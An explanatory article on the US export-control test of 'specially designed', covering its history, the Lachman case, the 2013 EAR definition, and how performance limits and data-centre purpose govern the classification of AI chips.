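# The "specially designed" test in export control and the classification of AI chips, software and model weights

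## What "specially designed" decides, and how it came to be defined

"Specially designed" is a phrase from export control law, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can leave the country. In the United States, it appears throughout the Commerce Control List, the list of controlled items in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations cover commercial goods, "dual-use" goods with both civil and military applications, and some military goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Many entries name a machine and also cover the parts, accessories or software "specially designed" for it. The phrase had no general legal definition until October 2013, and exporters, officials and judges had disagreed for decades over what it meant.

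The underlying question of what a thing was made for now also comes up with the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, with AI software, and with model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Most of these have many uses, and "specially designed" was hard to apply to parts with many uses long before anyone applied it to AI.

### How an exporter classifies an item

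American exporters classify their own products. They first check the United States Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), because an item on that list falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If the item is not there, they look for a matching entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090. The first digit gives the category (3 is electronics) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). The entry also lists the reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry is classified as EAR99.

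Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The exporter compares the item's reasons for control with a chart of countries, so the same machine may need a licence for one country but not for another. If the chart shows that a licence is required, the exporter checks whether a licence exception applies. Most EAR99 goods can be exported without a licence, but a sale to an embargoed country, to a buyer on a government blacklist or for a missile programme can still require one. An exporter in doubt may ask BIS for a formal classification.

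An export control list cannot name every item it needs to cover. ECCN 7A001, an example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), covers certain accelerometers, including angular or rotational ones that work at linear accelerations above 100 g. Regulators can define the accelerometers with a number, but they cannot do this for every component in every manufacturer's models, so the heading adds "specially designed components therefor". A component that meets this phrase falls under the entry along with the accelerometer. Otherwise, it is EAR99 unless another entry describes it.

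The phrase sometimes exempts items from an entry. A note to ECCN 1A002, which covers composite structures, excludes semi-finished items specially designed for sporting goods such as golf clubs. The phrase also does not cover every component of a controlled product. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a general-purpose integrated circuit, which is not "specially designed" for the controlled machine that contains it because its maker designed it for no particular application. To control such a circuit, regulators have to use the technical limits in Category 3, which now contains the entry for advanced AI chips.

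### Shared lists, no shared meaning

Much of the Commerce Control List implements agreements with other governments, and the phrase "specially designed" came from those agreements. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo of the Communist bloc through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). At a COCOM meeting in 1975, the American delegation explained that the committee had resorted to "specially designed" when it was hard to say exactly which equipment it wanted to embargo. By 1988 the phrase appeared more than 100 times on the American list.

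COCOM dissolved in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items, which each member applies through its own law. The Wassenaar lists still use "specially designed" without defining it, so each member has to supply its own meaning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted in 2012 that only one of the four multilateral export control regimes, the Missile Technology Control Regime, had a definition. BIS also could not simply replace the phrase on the American list with the names of the parts it had in mind. It would have had to draw up the names, propose them to the regimes and wait for approval, which it expected to take many years.

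The missile regime, which seven governments formed in 1987 to restrict exports useful for missiles, adopted a narrow definition. Its text, reproduced in ION Geophysical's *ION Comments on "Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), refers to unique properties that distinguish an item for a predetermined purpose. Equipment counts as specially designed for a missile only "if it has no other function or use", and a production machine counts only if it cannot make other types of component. This makes the test predictable, because one real alternative use is enough to show that an item is not specially designed, but a manufacturer can add such a use on purpose.

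European Union law has a looser version for one group of products. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. In guidelines from October 2024, the European Commission took this to mean that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development and design, though the product may have other uses. People also use facial recognition for identification and authentication, so it does not qualify automatically. It may qualify where it can monitor or analyse stored video, but the exporter must still examine whether it was specially designed for covert surveillance. Adding a harmless side function does not exempt a product under this standard, but the exporter has to rank the purposes of a product that may have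 had several from the start.

### United States v. Lachman

American courts had to choose between a narrow and a broad reading of "specially designed" in a case about a control panel. In 1985 Fiber Materials, an American company, agreed through its British subsidiary to supply an Indian defence laboratory with a hot isostatic press and a panel to run it. Such a press squeezes material with equal pressure from every direction, making carbon material dense enough for rocket components, including those of nuclear-capable missiles. Chief Judge Boudin recounts in *United States v. Lachman* (2008) that both Britain and the United States required a licence for presses with a cavity five inches or more across. The contract called for an eighteen-inch cavity, and the company could not get a British licence.

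In January 1987 the parties changed the order to a press of 4.9 inches. On the day of the change, the company's president, Maurice Subilia, signed a letter telling the Indian government that the panel would have spare capacity for a larger vessel. The panel left the United States in April 1988 without a licence. The small press had two heating zones, but the panel had controllers for five and a switch to turn off the other three. Meanwhile the company ordered the components of a large press from manufacturers in Switzerland and England, who shipped them straight to India. In April 1991 the company's engineers assembled that press and connected it to the American panel.

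The relevant entry, then numbered 1312A, covered the larger presses and "specially designed" components, accessories and controls for them. Prosecutors argued that the panel qualified because its makers had designed it to run a large press, even if it could also run other things. The defendants answered that the phrase meant exclusively designed, and that this panel also ran a small press. The trial judge told the jury that a special purpose need not be exclusive, and in March 1995 the jury convicted Subilia, the chairman Walter Lachman and two companies. The defence then obtained the COCOM minutes of 1975, in which the American delegation had described specially designed equipment as equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". It also collected affidavits from former Commerce officials who had read the phrase the same way. In 2003 the judge concluded that his instruction had been wrong,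 found the regulation unconstitutionally vague and acquitted all the defendants.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court whose circuit includes Massachusetts, where the trial took place, reversed him. In *United States v. Lachman*, Circuit Judge Dyk (2004) found that dictionaries supported both readings, so he looked to the purpose of the export statute, which was to keep exports from adding to another country's military potential. An exclusive-use reading would defeat that purpose, since anyone could escape control by giving a sensitive item a second, permitted use. Dyk therefore held that a device is specially designed for a controlled commodity if someone intentionally created it for use with that commodity and it can be used that way in practice, not just in theory.

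Dyk rejected the defendants' sources for different reasons. He gave no weight to the COCOM minutes or to officials' private views because an exporter could not have consulted them; the government was still treating the minutes as classified at trial. Officials' remarks at industry seminars were public but too informal. The missile regime's definition was public and formal, but it dated from 1991, three years after the shipment, and Commerce had limited it to the "MTCR context". In answer to the vagueness argument, a sophisticated company that was unsure could have asked Commerce for an advisory opinion.

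The opinion's point about evasion is hard to fault, because the facts of the case illustrate it. The opinion is less persuasive when it treats the phrase as clear to anyone who knows the statute's purpose, since many people inside the government had understood it differently. Boudin partly answered this objection when the case returned in 2008. He observed that officials who spoke of exclusive use seemed to have been thinking mainly of general-purpose goods that happened to be used with a restricted item, and some of the former officials had conceded that exporting this panel would have broken the rule even on their own reading. He also found no sign that the defendants had actually believed in the exclusive-use reading when they shipped the panel. Lachman and Subilia each received three years' probation, part of it in confinement or home detention, and a $250,000 fine.

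In *Lachman*, the court interpreted one entry on a 1988 list. Commerce had asked the public in 1997 to help develop a definition, but it had still not published one when Dyk wrote the opinion in 2004.

### The definition of 2013

A reorganisation of military export controls finally produced a definition. President Obama ordered a review of the system in August 2009, and the resulting programme, Export Control Reform, set out to move less sensitive military items from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), the move would make it easier for allied forces to operate with American ones, give foreign manufacturers less reason to design American parts out of their products, and let officials spend their time on riskier transactions. The transferred items went into a new block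 of entries, the "600 series". The old Munitions List had covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for military equipment, usually without naming them. BIS needed a phrase of similar reach to avoid accidentally releasing some of those parts from control, and it chose "specially designed".

In July 2011, BIS first tried to define the term for parts and components without relying on the designer's intention. Commenters pointed out that a general-purpose part would have no settled status until somebody used it, and could become controlled if its first use was in a controlled machine. The second proposal, in June 2012, kept nine objectives from the first. One was that exporters, prosecutors and juries should be able to apply the definition without having to "investigate and divine the intentions of the original designer". Others were that it should exclude springs, bolts and rivets,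 work for software and materials as well as hardware, and not move goods into a stricter class than before. BIS kept the structure it calls "catch and release", in which a broad first paragraph covers items and a second excludes some of them. It also made intention relevant again in the second paragraph, where exporters could have an item excluded if they could prove the intention from documents of the time, such as contracts or marketing plans.

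The second proposal drew 31 comments. Most called it a marked improvement, though many still found it complicated and some of its terms ambiguous. Several argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was complicating a phrase with a plain, natural meaning. BIS replied that, from what it had seen in licence applications and heard from industry, companies interpreted the phrase differently. Some applied the missile regime's definition to all their products and others only to missile items. Many treated any part modified for a controlled machine as specially designed, however trivial the change, while others thought a part was not specially designed if its performance matched that of an uncontrolled one. As a result, similar companies were following different rules.

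Commenters also revived the exclusive-use reading, again citing the 1975 minutes. BIS answered that the minutes could not guide a new definition because COCOM had ceased to exist in 1994. That reply is weak, since the lists still used COCOM's wording. BIS also answered that an exclusive-use definition would not protect national security, which is the same reasoning as in *Lachman*.

ION Geophysical, a maker of seismic equipment for oil and gas exploration, pointed out that BIS had described its proposal as consistent with both *Lachman* and the missile regime's definition, although the two contradict each other. The company added that "as a result of development", a condition in the first paragraph, amounted to a test of design intent. BIS's final position was that the United States could adopt any definition consistent with its commitments to the regimes. That works if a regime's definition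 sets a minimum that members may exceed, but it does not reconcile *Lachman* with the missile regime's definition. The final definition does not fit *Lachman* exactly either. It releases a part whose maker can document that it developed the part for both controlled and uncontrolled goods, and the panel in *Lachman* served one controlled press and one uncontrolled press. BIS presented that release as existing practice, to which it had added a requirement for documentation.

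Other complaints concerned the burden. ION Geophysical wanted a proper study of the effect on small companies. BIS replied that such companies gain most from a written definition because they are the least likely to have export lawyers; before there was one, a firm outside the missile field had to read the *Lachman* opinion, ask for a classification or guess. The Industrial Fasteners Institute, which represents makers of nuts, bolts and rivets, broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for assurance that a different dimension or coating would not make an ordinary fastener "specially designed". The final rule confirmed that variations in form or fit would not disqualify the common parts it names. BIS accepted that the number of controlled items might rise, chiefly at firms that had read the phrase too narrowly.

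A separate notice had sought comments on whether BIS could drop the phrase and name the controlled components instead. Of the four responses, two were doubtful and two more hopeful, and BIS kept listing components by name as a long-term aim. Some commenters wanted BIS to try the definition on the 600 series alone first. BIS refused, and from 15 October 2013 the definition applied to every use of "specially designed" on the Commerce Control List.

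## The US test step by step: what it catches and what it releases

The 2013 definition is in section 772.1 of the EAR, and exporters need it only when the entry they are checking contains the words "specially designed". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* gives the text as of August 2026, which has a paragraph (a) that catches items, a paragraph (b) that releases some of them, and several notes. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November 2026, amends the same part of the regulations. Its summary describes new limits on advanced chips and overseas data centres but does not mention a change to this definition.

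A hypothetical company makes a cooling pump for a military aircraft listed in ECCN 9A610. Neither the Munitions List nor the Commerce Control List names such a pump, but paragraph .x of the entry covers parts and components "specially designed" for military aircraft. If the pump falls under 9A610.x, exporting it to almost any country requires a licence unless an exception applies. If it is EAR99, most exports need no licence.

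The company may have to apply the "specially designed" definition up to three times. It starts with the State Department's Munitions List, which uses nearly the same definition, then moves on to the 600 series and the rest of the Commerce Control List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), a part that is not specially designed at one stage may still be specially designed at the next. Many components that are not specially designed under the State Department's rules are specially designed under a .x paragraph. Within the 600 series, the company looks first at paragraph .y, which lists minor parts that are subject only to anti-terrorism controls, even if they are specially designed for military equipment. The pump is not among them, so the company turns to paragraph .x and applies the definition.

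### What paragraph (a) catches

Under paragraph (a)(1), an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that the entry describes. Development means every stage before serial production, including design research, prototypes and pilot production. "Peculiarly responsible" means the property directly accounts for the controlled performance or function. Other products may have the same property, so this is not an exclusive-use test.

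The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the standard with a garage-door opener. ECCN 1A007 covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends an encoded signal that makes another device act, so someone could use it to trigger a charge. It falls outside the entry because its range is short and its encoding is less advanced than such equipment usually requires. A transmitter with a longer range, encoding that prevents interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the standard. BIS describes the link between those properties and the entry as a "direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special".

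The example fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2012 statement that being "capable of use in" a controlled item is not enough. It also leaves room for judgement, since BIS does not specify the range or level of encoding at which a transmitter would be caught.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the test for parts to catch more items and rely less on judgement. Paragraph (a)(2) covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" an item that either control list names or describes. In its 2013 rule, BIS explained that ten people with the same facts should reach the same answer about a part, and that "peculiarly responsible" was too subjective to achieve this alone. It added that an unsophisticated part can deserve control because a sophisticated machine cannot run without it.

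The narrower 2012 proposal covered only parts necessary for the controlled item "to function as designed". Commenters asked whether anti-lock brakes or airbags modified for a military vehicle would count, and BIS dropped that condition. The proposal also applied the words "as a result of development" to parts, which ION Geophysical criticised as a test of design intent. The final text keeps those words only in (a)(1).

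The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an online series of yes/no questions, defines the types of item in (a)(2). A component is an assembly that is useful only together with a complete product, and a part is a single piece that people cannot normally take apart without ruining it. Accessories and attachments, such as the grass-collecting bag on a riding lawnmower, make a product more useful but are not necessary for its operation.

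The pump is a component for use in a military aircraft, so (a)(2) catches it whatever its designers intended. For a catch-all paragraph such as 9A610.x, which covers unnamed parts, exporters may skip (a)(1) and go straight to (a)(2). They may also start with paragraph (b), since a part that meets any one of its releases is not specially designed.

### Releases that do not depend on the designer's plans

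Paragraph (b)(1) releases a part if a government ruling has placed it in a paragraph that does not use "specially designed" or has designated it EAR99. The ruling can be a State Department decision on which agency's rules apply or a BIS classification that other agencies have cleared. BIS added this release in 2013 to preserve older rulings, but companies can also ask for new ones. For a new ruling, the Departments of Commerce, State and Defense must all agree that the part does not warrant control. This is the only release available to a pump designed for military aircraft and used in nothing else. Without such a ruling, the pump is specially designed and falls under 9A610.x.

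Paragraph (b)(2) releases screws, bolts, rivets and other fasteners, along with washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wire and solder. Their shape, material and original purpose do not matter, so the bolts that hold the pump in place are released from 9A610.x even if the company made them for that aircraft. The pump itself does not qualify, however simple it is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the paragraph to the hardware it names. The release applies only to entries that use the words "specially designed". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, other entries may name the same fastener or cover "parts" without that qualifier.

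Paragraph (b)(3) covers parts already in ordinary commercial use. It releases a part that matches one used in another product if that product is or was in production and is either not "enumerated" or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons (AT-only). An item is enumerated if its entry is not a catch-all and has a reason for control beyond anti-terrorism. ECCN 2A226, for example, enumerates valves by their size, seal and alloy. For this definition, BIS treats 14 entries or parts of entries as AT-only, including 3A991 in electronics, 4A994 in computers and 9A991, which includes civil aircraft.

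If the manufacturer also fits the cooling pump to a civil truck that is EAR99 and in production, paragraph (b)(3) releases the pump. This holds even if the company originally designed the pump for the military aircraft and thought of trucks only years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that such a part "has crossed over into broader commercial applicability". The release does not depend on sales figures either, so it still applies in a year when air forces buy more of the pumps than truck makers do.

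The part must have the same function and performance as the one in the uncontrolled product, and the same or "equivalent" form and fit. A part is equivalent if the maker changed its form only to make it fit. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company reshapes a civil aircraft's fuel pump to fit into a military aircraft. The two pumps are equivalent unless the company also uses stronger materials so that the pump works at a higher pressure. Similarly, the cooling pump would still be released if it had a new mounting bracket, but not if it had a higher pressure rating. For software, form means the design, logic flow and algorithms, and fit means the ability to connect with another item.

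A prototype truck would not be enough, because (b)(3) requires a product in production. A product stays in production if its maker only improves its reliability or reduces its cost. A new version with different basic performance counts as in development until it enters production.

An extra condition applies when the entry under review is itself AT-only. ECCN 9A990, for example, covers certain tractors and their specially designed parts. Paragraph (b)(3) does not release a gasket that fits only those tractors, even though the tractors are lightly controlled. It can release a gasket that also fits an EAR99 pick-up truck, or an aircraft in another AT-only entry, if that truck or aircraft is in production.

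### Releases that depend on what the developer knew

The last three releases depend on what the developer knew about the part's future use while developing it. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty.

Paragraph (b)(4) releases a part that its developer knew would be for use in both a controlled product and an uncontrolled or AT-only one. A pump planned from the start for both the military aircraft and the civil truck qualifies. The company does not have to sell it for the truck first or expect the truck to be the larger market.

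Paragraph (b)(5) releases general-purpose parts, whose developers had no particular product or type of product in mind. BIS gives the F/A-18 fighter as an example of a particular product and "an aircraft or machine tool" as examples of a type. The paragraph would release a catalogue pump developed to move coolant in any machine, but not one developed for aircraft in general.

BIS's guidance on (b)(5) is not fully consistent with that text. In its FAQs, BIS answers a question about a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft by saying that (b)(5) releases general-purpose parts. But the developer of such a part had types of product in mind, including machine tools and aircraft, which the definition gives as examples. A company in this position would be safer relying on (b)(4), if it can show that some of the intended products were uncontrolled or AT-only.

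Paragraph (b)(6) releases parts developed for a mixture of AT-only and EAR99 products, or for EAR99 products alone. BIS added it in 2013 to keep (b)(4) simple, and it is mainly useful for AT-only entries that use the term "specially designed". It would also release a pump that the company developed only for the civil truck, even if an aircraft manufacturer later adopted it.

All three releases require documents from the time of development that together establish what the developer knew. BIS's examples are concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts. BIS declined to add military specifications to the list because such a specification is only one factor and generally does not decide which rules apply to an item. A company that relies on one of these releases must keep the documents under the EAR's record-keeping rules. A reseller that did not develop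 the part must get them from the developer or find another reliable source for the part's history.

If the company planned the pump for both vehicles but the truck is not yet in production, the outcome depends on the evidence rule. (b)(4) releases the pump if a marketing plan or contract from the design phase shows that it was also meant for the truck. Without such records, the pump falls under 9A610.x, even if the engineers remember designing it for both vehicles. The company can reconsider the classification if the documents turn up later. Once the truck enters production with the pump inside it, (b)(3) releases the pump with or without the records.

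### Items that cannot use the releases

Paragraph (b) can release only parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. Only (a)(1) applies to materials and to complete products, which the EAR calls "end items". They are specially designed if and only if their development gave them the properties in the entry. A company that developed a complete machine for both controlled and uncontrolled work therefore cannot use (b)(4), however good its records are.

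The difference between a component and a finished device can therefore be very important. An end item is ready for its intended use and needs only ammunition, fuel or another source of energy. Examples from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) include ships, aircraft, computers and milling machines. BIS also contrasted two lasers. A laser built into a saw to help the operator line up a cut is a component, while one that shows a person where to hang a picture straight is "equipment", a term that does not appear in paragraph (b).

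Paragraph (b) does not release technology (information needed to develop, make or use an item) either. Paragraph (a)(1) formally covers technology, because the EAR's term "item" includes it, but seldom applies in practice because the list generally controls technology through another defined term, "required". The 2012 proposal would have caught software without offering any release. After a commenter objected, BIS opened paragraph (b) to software, except for (b)(2), which covers only simple hardware.

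To use a note that removes items from control, such as the sporting-goods note to ECCN 1A002, an exporter applies paragraph (a) and ignores the releases in paragraph (b). If those releases applied, a part covered by one of them would no longer be "specially designed" for sporting goods and would lose its exemption. The breadth of (a)(2) helps the exporter here, because that paragraph extends to parts for products that the list merely "describes", and a product mentioned in an exemption counts as described.

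### Identical parts with different classifications

Because of the evidence rule, two identical pumps can have different classifications. Suppose two companies each design the same pump for the military aircraft and a future truck, but only the first keeps its marketing plan. Before the truck enters production, the first company's pump is EAR99 and the second's falls under 9A610.x, although both pumps have the same military value.

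Paragraph (b)(3) limits how long this difference can last. It compares a part with a matching part in an uncontrolled product, and its wording does not require both to come from the same maker. Once a truck with the first company's pump is in production, the second company can rely on that comparison to release its own pump. The difference is permanent only if no such truck reaches production, for example because its manufacturer cancels it. The first company's pump then remains EAR99 because of a plan that was never carried out.

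In the 2013 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that an item's classification should depend on its development and production, not on how people later use it. Exporters can then classify a part before its first sale, and a new military customer does not change the classification. The American Association of Exporters and Importers complained that the State Department's parallel proposal still seemed to focus on design intent rather than national security interests. The criticism applies equally to (b)(4), (b)(5) and (b)(6) in the Commerce version, although BIS said it wanted to avoid questions of intention.

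BIS acknowledged that requiring documents was "a more aggressive control stance" than many companies thought was in force. It defended the requirement as a way to keep control of the items the government cares about and to make the rules more predictable. It also said the requirement added no burden beyond ordinary compliance work, which is hard to reconcile with that acknowledgment. Small manufacturers are probably less likely than large ones to have their old design files, although BIS had presented the written definition as a particular help to small companies.

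Some commenters worried about decades-old parts whose history nobody could reconstruct. BIS answered that a part developed for ordinary products, or for no particular purpose, had probably been used in an ordinary product by now, so (b)(3) would release it. This answer works well for old parts with a civil market, but not for a new part or one whose civil version never reached production.

A company could also write a civil use into its plans in the hope of a release, and (b)(4) does not require it ever to build the civil product. A stray memo should not be enough, because the documents as a whole must show knowledge, a word that BIS substituted for "reasonable expectation" in the final rule. But a genuine civil plan would release the part, however useful the part was to a foreign air force. BIS accepted this consequence, writing that the government has an obligation to list by name any item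 that is important enough to control regardless of what its designer intended.

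## AI chips and servers: performance limits and the data-centre question

BIS controls AI chips by how fast they calculate. ECCN 3A090, which it created in October 2022, covers integrated circuits above certain performance limits, and 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such circuits. Neither entry depends on a "specially designed" test, which would have suited these processors poorly because they also run weather simulations and render films.

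Some servers were already classified under other entries, for example because of their encryption. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added a .z paragraph to nine entries to cover products that also meet the limits in 3A090 or 4A090. The chip rules therefore still apply to a server with a controlled AI chip if it is classified as an encryption product.

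### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of two. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which gives the same TPP at both sizes. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

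The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic circuits made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that manufacturers use at about 16 nanometres and below. Without this measure, a buyer could replace one large controlled chip with several small, efficient ones, each below the TPP limit.

Nvidia advertises the SXM version of its H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data. The EAR uses the rate without this shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing that by the chip's area, 814 square millimetres, gives a performance density of about 19.4.

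ECCN 3A090 has two paragraphs for processors:

- Paragraph .a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- Paragraph .b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

The H100 is more than three times over the higher TPP limit, so it falls under 3A090.a whatever Nvidia designed it for.

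### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centres

The classification of slower chips still depends partly on their purpose. A note to 3A090 excludes a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for use in data centres. Without this exclusion, 3A090 would cover many gaming and workstation products that exceed the density limits.

Nvidia's L4 and GeForce RTX 4070 Ti show the effect. Both use the AD104 chip, which has an area of about 294.5 square millimetres. The L4 is a server card cooled by the server's airflow, while the RTX 4070 Ti is a gaming card. The table below compares them with the H100 and with the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China.

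| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered by .a |
| L4 | 242.5 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Covered by .a |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 320.5 | 2,564 | 8.7 | Excluded as a gaming product |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below the limits |

The RTX 4070 Ti is about a third faster than the L4 by this measure, yet only the L4 is controlled. The L4 has twice as much memory and uses far less power, but none of the limits in 3A090 is based on memory size or power use, so the cards are treated differently only because of their purpose.

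"Designed or marketed" is easier to apply than a test of the designer's intentions, because advertisements and product pages are public. It is also broad, since either design or marketing is enough. A company that develops a chip for games and later advertises it for servers loses the exclusion. Under the "specially designed" test, by contrast, selling to a new kind of customer does not undo a release based on development documents.

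The phrase leaves some cases open. A workstation card may suit both an office computer and a server rack, and a reseller may advertise a gaming card for data centres without the manufacturer's agreement. The AD104 chip has no obvious purpose until Nvidia decides which card to put it in. BIS's proposed 2011 definition of "specially designed" had left the status of general-purpose parts similarly unclear.

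Companies had complained about complexity even before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this exclusion in 2023. One commenter on the 2022 rule said that only a small group of experts could fully understand it and that cautious companies would block legitimate exports. Another estimated that it affected tens of millions of items. BIS rejected the first criticism but simplified the calculations in 3A090. The new exclusion works against that simplification, because a company with a chip below 4,800 TPP may have to judge the chip's purpose after calculating its performance.

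### The presumption at the foundry

A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, may be unable to determine a chip's performance or purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first told foundries to treat it as a warning sign if a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips use. In a later rule on foundries' checks, BIS (2025) concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. Customers could misstate a chip's performance, and contracts could prevent a foundry from examining the design file. A customer could also order a modest chip and have a separate packaging company build it into a controlled product.

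Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced logic chip, roughly one made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways.

The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, and it also accepts "authorised" designers for a limited time. Authorised designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and agree to supply information that the foundry then reports to BIS. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) moved their deadline to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, only companies that have applied can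 be authorised designers, and only for 180 days.

The other two ways depend on the number of transistors. If the foundry packages the chip itself outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it can confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion. Otherwise, an approved packaging company can confirm this. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the 2025 rule scheduled the limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

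BIS preferred these tests because a foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can check the transistor count with the packager. But a designer cannot overcome the presumption by proving that its chip is for gaming. Nvidia's AD104 has about 35.8 billion transistors, which exceeds the current limit, but Nvidia avoids the presumption because it is an approved designer. If an unapproved company designed an identical chip solely for gaming, its foundry would have to treat it as a data-centre chip.

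The rule of 19 November 2026 removed the transistor-count routes for designers that are in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or whose ultimate parent is, according to the Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). These groups cover countries that raise national security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The change also affects designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia and splitting their designs into chips with transistor counts below the limit.

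The effect on Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, was immediate. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that TSMC ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence. Until then, some Chinese AI chip designers had been using its 7-nanometre process. TSMC now generally limits affected customers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. It also checks their parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes. The list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

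This makes evasion harder but also burdens ordinary products. A Chinese company that designs a 7-nanometre phone processor faces the same presumption as one that designs an AI accelerator, even if nobody would put the phone chip in a data centre.

### Designing a chip to fit the limits

The strongest argument against performance limits is that manufacturers can design products to fall just below them. The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it calculated fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its controlled chips but had slower connections. BIS then found that chips outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. In October 2023 it dropped the connection speed test from 3A090 and adopted the present limits.

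Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just under those limits. Its TPP was 2,368, below the 2,400 limit, and its density was 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP would be controlled. It was much slower than the H100 at calculation but read its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. Memory speed often determines how quickly a trained model can generate text, so the H20 was more useful for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

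On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other Nvidia chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can impose such a requirement through an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company, without amending the control list. The H20 therefore remained outside 3A090 even though Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to China.

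A letter is quick, but competitors cannot look it up in the regulations, and it does not bind a company that has not received one. A test based only on data-centre purpose would have caught the H20 from the start, since Nvidia sold it openly for that use, but it would also have caught many slow server chips of little value for AI. The H20 is stronger evidence that BIS had left out an important measurement than that using performance limits is a mistake.

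The next rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and uses memory bandwidth as well as TPP. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS used to presume denial of licences to export these chips to China and Macau, but now decides case by case. The rule names Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that BIS seems to have chosen the limits to fit existing chips, much as Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the earlier limits.

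These chips remain under 3A090 and still need a licence. To qualify for case-by-case review, they must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer needs procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the total TPP of exports may not exceed half the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

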